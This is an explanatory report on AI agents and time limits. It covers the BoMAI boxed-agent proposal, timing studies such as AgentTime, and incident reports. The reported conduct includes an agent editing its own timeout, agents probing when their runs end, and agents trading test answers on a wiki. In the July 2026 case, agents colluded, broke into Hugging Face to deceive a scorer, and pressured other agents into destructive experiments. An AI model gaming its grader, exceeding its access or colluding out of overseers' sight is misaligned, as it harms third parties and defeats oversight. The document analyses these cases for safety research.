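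Human checks also add delays that a faster AI can't shorten. An operator could run the project much faster by removing the checks, but would lose the safeguard that the example relies on.

### A sealed room instead of a time limit

Another way to limit an AI's goals is to prevent its effects on the outside world from changing its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent designed this way, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). "Myopic" means that it tries to maximise reward only in the current episode.

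BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for the remaining steps. The operator can leave and act on what the agent wrote only after the episode has ended.

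All of BoMAI's rewards for the episode are final by the time it can affect the outside world, so taking over a bank or a data centre would add nothing to them. This safety argument depends on the closed door. The episode also has a time limit, but Cohen and colleagues include it only to ensure that the episode ends.

Faster thinking doesn't weaken this argument. In a one-hour episode, an agent at 1,000 times human speed gets 1,000 hours of subjective time, which it can use to write better answers or influence the operator. But any outside event it causes can only happen after its last reward, so its goal horizon doesn't change. The theory already allows for unlimited thinking, because BoMAI always chooses the best plan according to its model of the world.

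That model has to be right about where reward comes from. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and someone could change the memory later. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is stored, and try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that eventually alters it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits past experience just as well as the belief that rewards are final once the operator gives them.

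Cohen and colleagues try to rule out the wrong belief by penalising models of the world that use a lot of memory during an episode. An agent that thinks outside events can affect its current reward has to keep track of those events as well as the room, which should take extra memory. Their formula multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1 for each extra unit of memory. With β at one half, ten extra units reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. They prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will very probably eventually settle on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

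The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among those the agent considers. This makes BoMAI impossible to build in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.
- Accurate models that include outside influences on reward really do need more memory. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared programs for ten simulated control tasks and found that larger tasks tended to need larger neural networks. They don't claim that this settles the question.
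- No information leaves the room during an episode, and nobody tampers with the computer. Their proposed room has a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers. If the pressure rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole room, operator included.

The result also holds only in the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

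BoMAI could still try to manipulate the operator during the episode, for example by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That reply is weaker if the operator has to use BoMAI's work and can't tell which part of it is harmful. BoMAI also has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct, and people could act on a wrong answer for years.

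*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) suggests putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question. Each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and both would lose if the door opened early. The operator would still have to read the debate at human speed, and neither agent could browse the web or run experiments outside.

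The design also assumes that the agent's goal is reward in the current episode. A language model in the same room might have learned a goal that extends past the episode. It would then have a reason to influence what the operator does after leaving, and the faster it ran, the more carefully it could plan what to say before the door opened.

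## How current AI agents behave under time limits

Researchers have tested whether agents can keep track of time and use it as asked. Several other reports describe agents that tried to extend a time limit, find out when it would end their run, or cheat before it did. The tests measure ability and provide little evidence about motive, since an agent can be good at finishing on time without minding when its operator stops it, and one that can't tell five minutes from fifteen may still remove a limit that gets in its way.

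### Asking an agent to work for an hour

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave AI agents 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, coding, office work, web research and machine-learning research. They told each agent to work on a task for a stated time and to do it as well as it could. Each agent got every task three times, starting fresh each time, and each stated time was typically four times as long as the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Across all the tasks, the stated times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours.

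The agents could run past these requested times. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and let the agents decide when to stop. A hidden backstop ended a run only at twice the longest time requested for that task, and just 41 runs reached it. The study therefore measures how well agents control their running time. It can't show whether they would try to escape a time limit, because they weren't given one.

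The main experiment covered 1,991 runs by three agents: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In the table, "on time" means within 5% of the requested time. The typical miss is the factor by which running time differed from the requested time, so 1 would be perfect. The last column compares runs of the same task.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
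|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time was requested. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one programming contest problem, Fable worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150.

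Fable ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI models in Codex, so the software around the model might have caused the difference. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the software on a smaller set of tasks. Astra's on-time share fell from 61% in Codex to 27% in Claude Code, but its running time still followed the requested time far more closely than Fable's did in either program.

### Finishing on time without working

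An agent can also meet a time request by waiting. Of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, 14 explicitly slept after appearing to finish, and another 74 re-checked earlier work. Among the 49 on-time runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question, 14 slept, 24 re-checked, and only 11 were still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end.

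An agent told to spend an hour on a ten-minute task can reasonably sleep. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say that neither sleeping nor stopping early is evidence that an agent is evading its monitors. But an operator can't tell from the running time how much work an agent did.

Extra time often made little difference. The longest time requested was usually 16 times the shortest, but scores rose on only about a quarter of tasks and stayed the same on nearly two-thirds. An agent that has already done all it can on a task gains nothing from a later deadline, so the task gives it no reason to seek one. There were exceptions, such as a computer-use task on which Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes of work and 100% when asked for an hour.

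The study used one wording of the instruction and ran each agent once per task and request, apart from some repeated questions. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so the study is much better evidence of how agents behave over minutes and hours than over days.

### How agents tell the time

A language model has no internal clock, so it has to estimate how much time has passed from what it can read, such as the timestamps in a log. When asked how long a finished run had taken, Sol was typically wrong by 7% if it could see the whole session. After the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, Sol was wrong by a factor of 5.4, and Fable and Astra by a factor of about 2.6. With an elapsed-time tool, all three gave almost exact answers.

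Having a clock helps only if the agent checks it. When Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time. It then paced itself as if the 75 seconds had just started, and answered after 15 minutes.

The agents were worse at predicting how long a task would take. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median run took Fable 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. Sol overestimated by a factor of about three on average. The payback test requires an agent to predict how long a detour will take before deciding whether to make it. An agent that overestimated threefold would expect the six-hour detour in the earlier example to take 18 hours and would wrongly reject it for exceeding the 16-hour limit.

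Garikaparthi's *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models made large errors when predicting their own running time. Cheng and colleagues found that agents often failed to recognize when their information was too old to rely on, even when given timestamps.

In *Real-time deadlines reveal fragile temporal adaptation in LLM strategic dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of models negotiate under a real-time deadline. The models reached more deals when told the remaining time at each turn than when told only the overall limit. They did far better still when the limit was a number of turns. This suggests that they could negotiate under a limit but could not keep track of time.

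The elapsed-time tool corrected agents' estimates of how long finished runs had taken, but agents that could check the time still forecast and paced their work poorly. An operator can't rely on these weaknesses to last, because training can improve pacing, as it did for the model that Ma and colleagues taught to use a clock.

### Changing a limit, or finding out when it falls

An AI agent tried to extend its own time limit as early as 2024. The Japanese company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist, a system that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. When some experiments took longer than Sakana allowed, the system tried to edit the code to allow more time instead of making the experiments faster.

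Such an edit takes moments and helps in the same run, so it passes the payback test at almost any thinking speed. The limit applied to the system's experiments, and a human programmer whose test keeps timing out might make the same edit, so it doesn't show that the system was trying to keep itself running. Sakana had left the limit in code that the system could change. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko avoided this by keeping their timer outside the agent's workspace, where the agent could neither see nor alter it.

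An agent that can't change a time limit may still try to find out when it will take effect. In September 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published a report on agents believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite its finding that agents used an external "heartbeat" (the term usually means a signal repeated at regular intervals) to probe when their runs would end.

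Knowing the end time would help an agent decide which detours it still has time to benefit from, and would help with ordinary planning, such as leaving enough time to submit an answer. The probing shows that agents tried to find out how long a run would last, but it doesn't show that they wanted to keep running after it ended.

The same report describes agents using a public wiki to pass information between runs. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages over six weeks, posted under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves, while Fortune (2026) puts the period at roughly two months. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), agents used the wiki to trade answers on a timed test, and volunteers have since found other sites where agents gathered.

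Agents can get around a time limit, without changing it, by sharing answers. If one agent needs an hour to solve a question and another can copy the answer in a minute, the second agent has 59 minutes left for other work. Its answers can then reflect more work than it had time to do itself. It is unclear from the messages whether the time limit led agents to share, since copying would be tempting on a hard test even without a limit.

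### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In the best-documented case, agents at OpenAI cooperated for days and, in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden item as proof.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

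| Time in July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7th, about 21:00 | The first runs in METR's data begin |
| 8th, by 17:00 | Some agents are exchanging messages |
| 8th, about 23:00 | One agent sets up what becomes the main message board |
| 9th, morning | Agents gain control of an outside customer's rented computing space |
| 10th, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11th, about 04:40 | The same agent gets access to files on a Hugging Face server |
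| 11th, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's systems |
| 12th, about 01:30 | A large share of the runs stop at once |
| 13th | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents took four hours to find a general way to produce the hidden items without solving the tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators.

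The agents didn't stop there, because the benchmark's published description had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject such answers. They spent the following days trying to deceive this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. But METR understands that OpenAI never used that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

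The attack shows that agents will seek computers, credentials and information within hours when those seem useful for a task. The agents went from reading files to running code on Hugging Face's systems in about eleven hours, which would fit within a one-day deadline. The attack also shows that agents can take detours that aren't worthwhile. The payback test gives the right answer only if the agent knows what its score depends on, and these agents were wrong about that.

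METR had an AI label every motive expressed in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66, and a wish to help other agents in 21. METR didn't check these labels in detail. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it might be unethical. One refused to take part, but these concerns rarely stopped the others.

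METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. The teamwork differed from that in the compiler and Bun projects, where people had set up the agents to share the work. METR didn't investigate how fast the agents thought, so the case doesn't show how much serial speed contributed.

A time limit on each run would not have restricted the group's work in the same way, because agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July could read what earlier agents had written and quickly join in. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July by replacing the system that held it, but agents were sending messages again within 20 hours of the first new runs in METR's data.

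### What agents did as their budgets ran out

Each agent had a limited budget, and some agents used the last of theirs to help others. The published messages don't give the budgets' sizes, so readers can't tell whether they were measured in hours, tokens or something else. The budgets still acted like deadlines, because an agent with little left could do little more on its own task.

The agent that set up the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Other agents, near the end of their runs, left behind programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers. The programs could have disrupted the scoring and made those agents fail, and the agents would no longer be running when the reports arrived. One program eventually revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

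Some agents gave this help under pressure. A coordinating agent assigned others to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One such agent agreed to try something that might permanently crash its workspace. It never posted again, and its transcript ends just after the experiment.

An agent in this position may lose very little by helping others. With ten minutes left, it can't complete an hour-long detour for its own task, but it may have time to pass on a discovery that saves hundreds of other agents an hour each. An agent with plenty of budget may also lose little by helping if it thinks its own task is already lost. One agent gave up a very large budget for an experiment on those grounds, after others urged it to.

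Agents also protected their own chances of success. The agent that first suggested leaving reporting programs behind deleted its own a few minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Another promised to run a destructive experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It appears to have agreed in the end, but METR isn't sure it ran the experiment.

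These examples show that agents near the end of their budgets sometimes worked for others, but METR doesn't report what share of such agents did so.

The agents knowingly risked ending their own runs, so simple self-preservation fits the behaviour poorly. Bostrom's observation that a software agent with many duplicates may care little about the survival of one fits it better. In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned helping "peers" or the "collective", which might mean that they had goals extending beyond their own runs. But a researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes required them to collaborate, and they may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. METR did not investigate what caused the behaviour.

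### The limits of METR's investigation

OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Agents had used similar message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed scope excluded both of these, as well as whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They could not run the research model that most of the agents were copies of, so they could not test how it would behave with a different task or budget. They had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It estimates its transcripts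 cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board in the week it studied.

Nobody could have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in that time, as many were millions of tokens long. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine testing. METR noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out.

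The investigation also does not show what these agents would have done on reaching their limits. Many runs stopped together on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack. METR thinks that something outside the agents, rather than their budgets, probably ended these runs. Those agents probably had no chance to choose a final answer or decide how to use their last hours. METR did not examine the ends of their transcripts.
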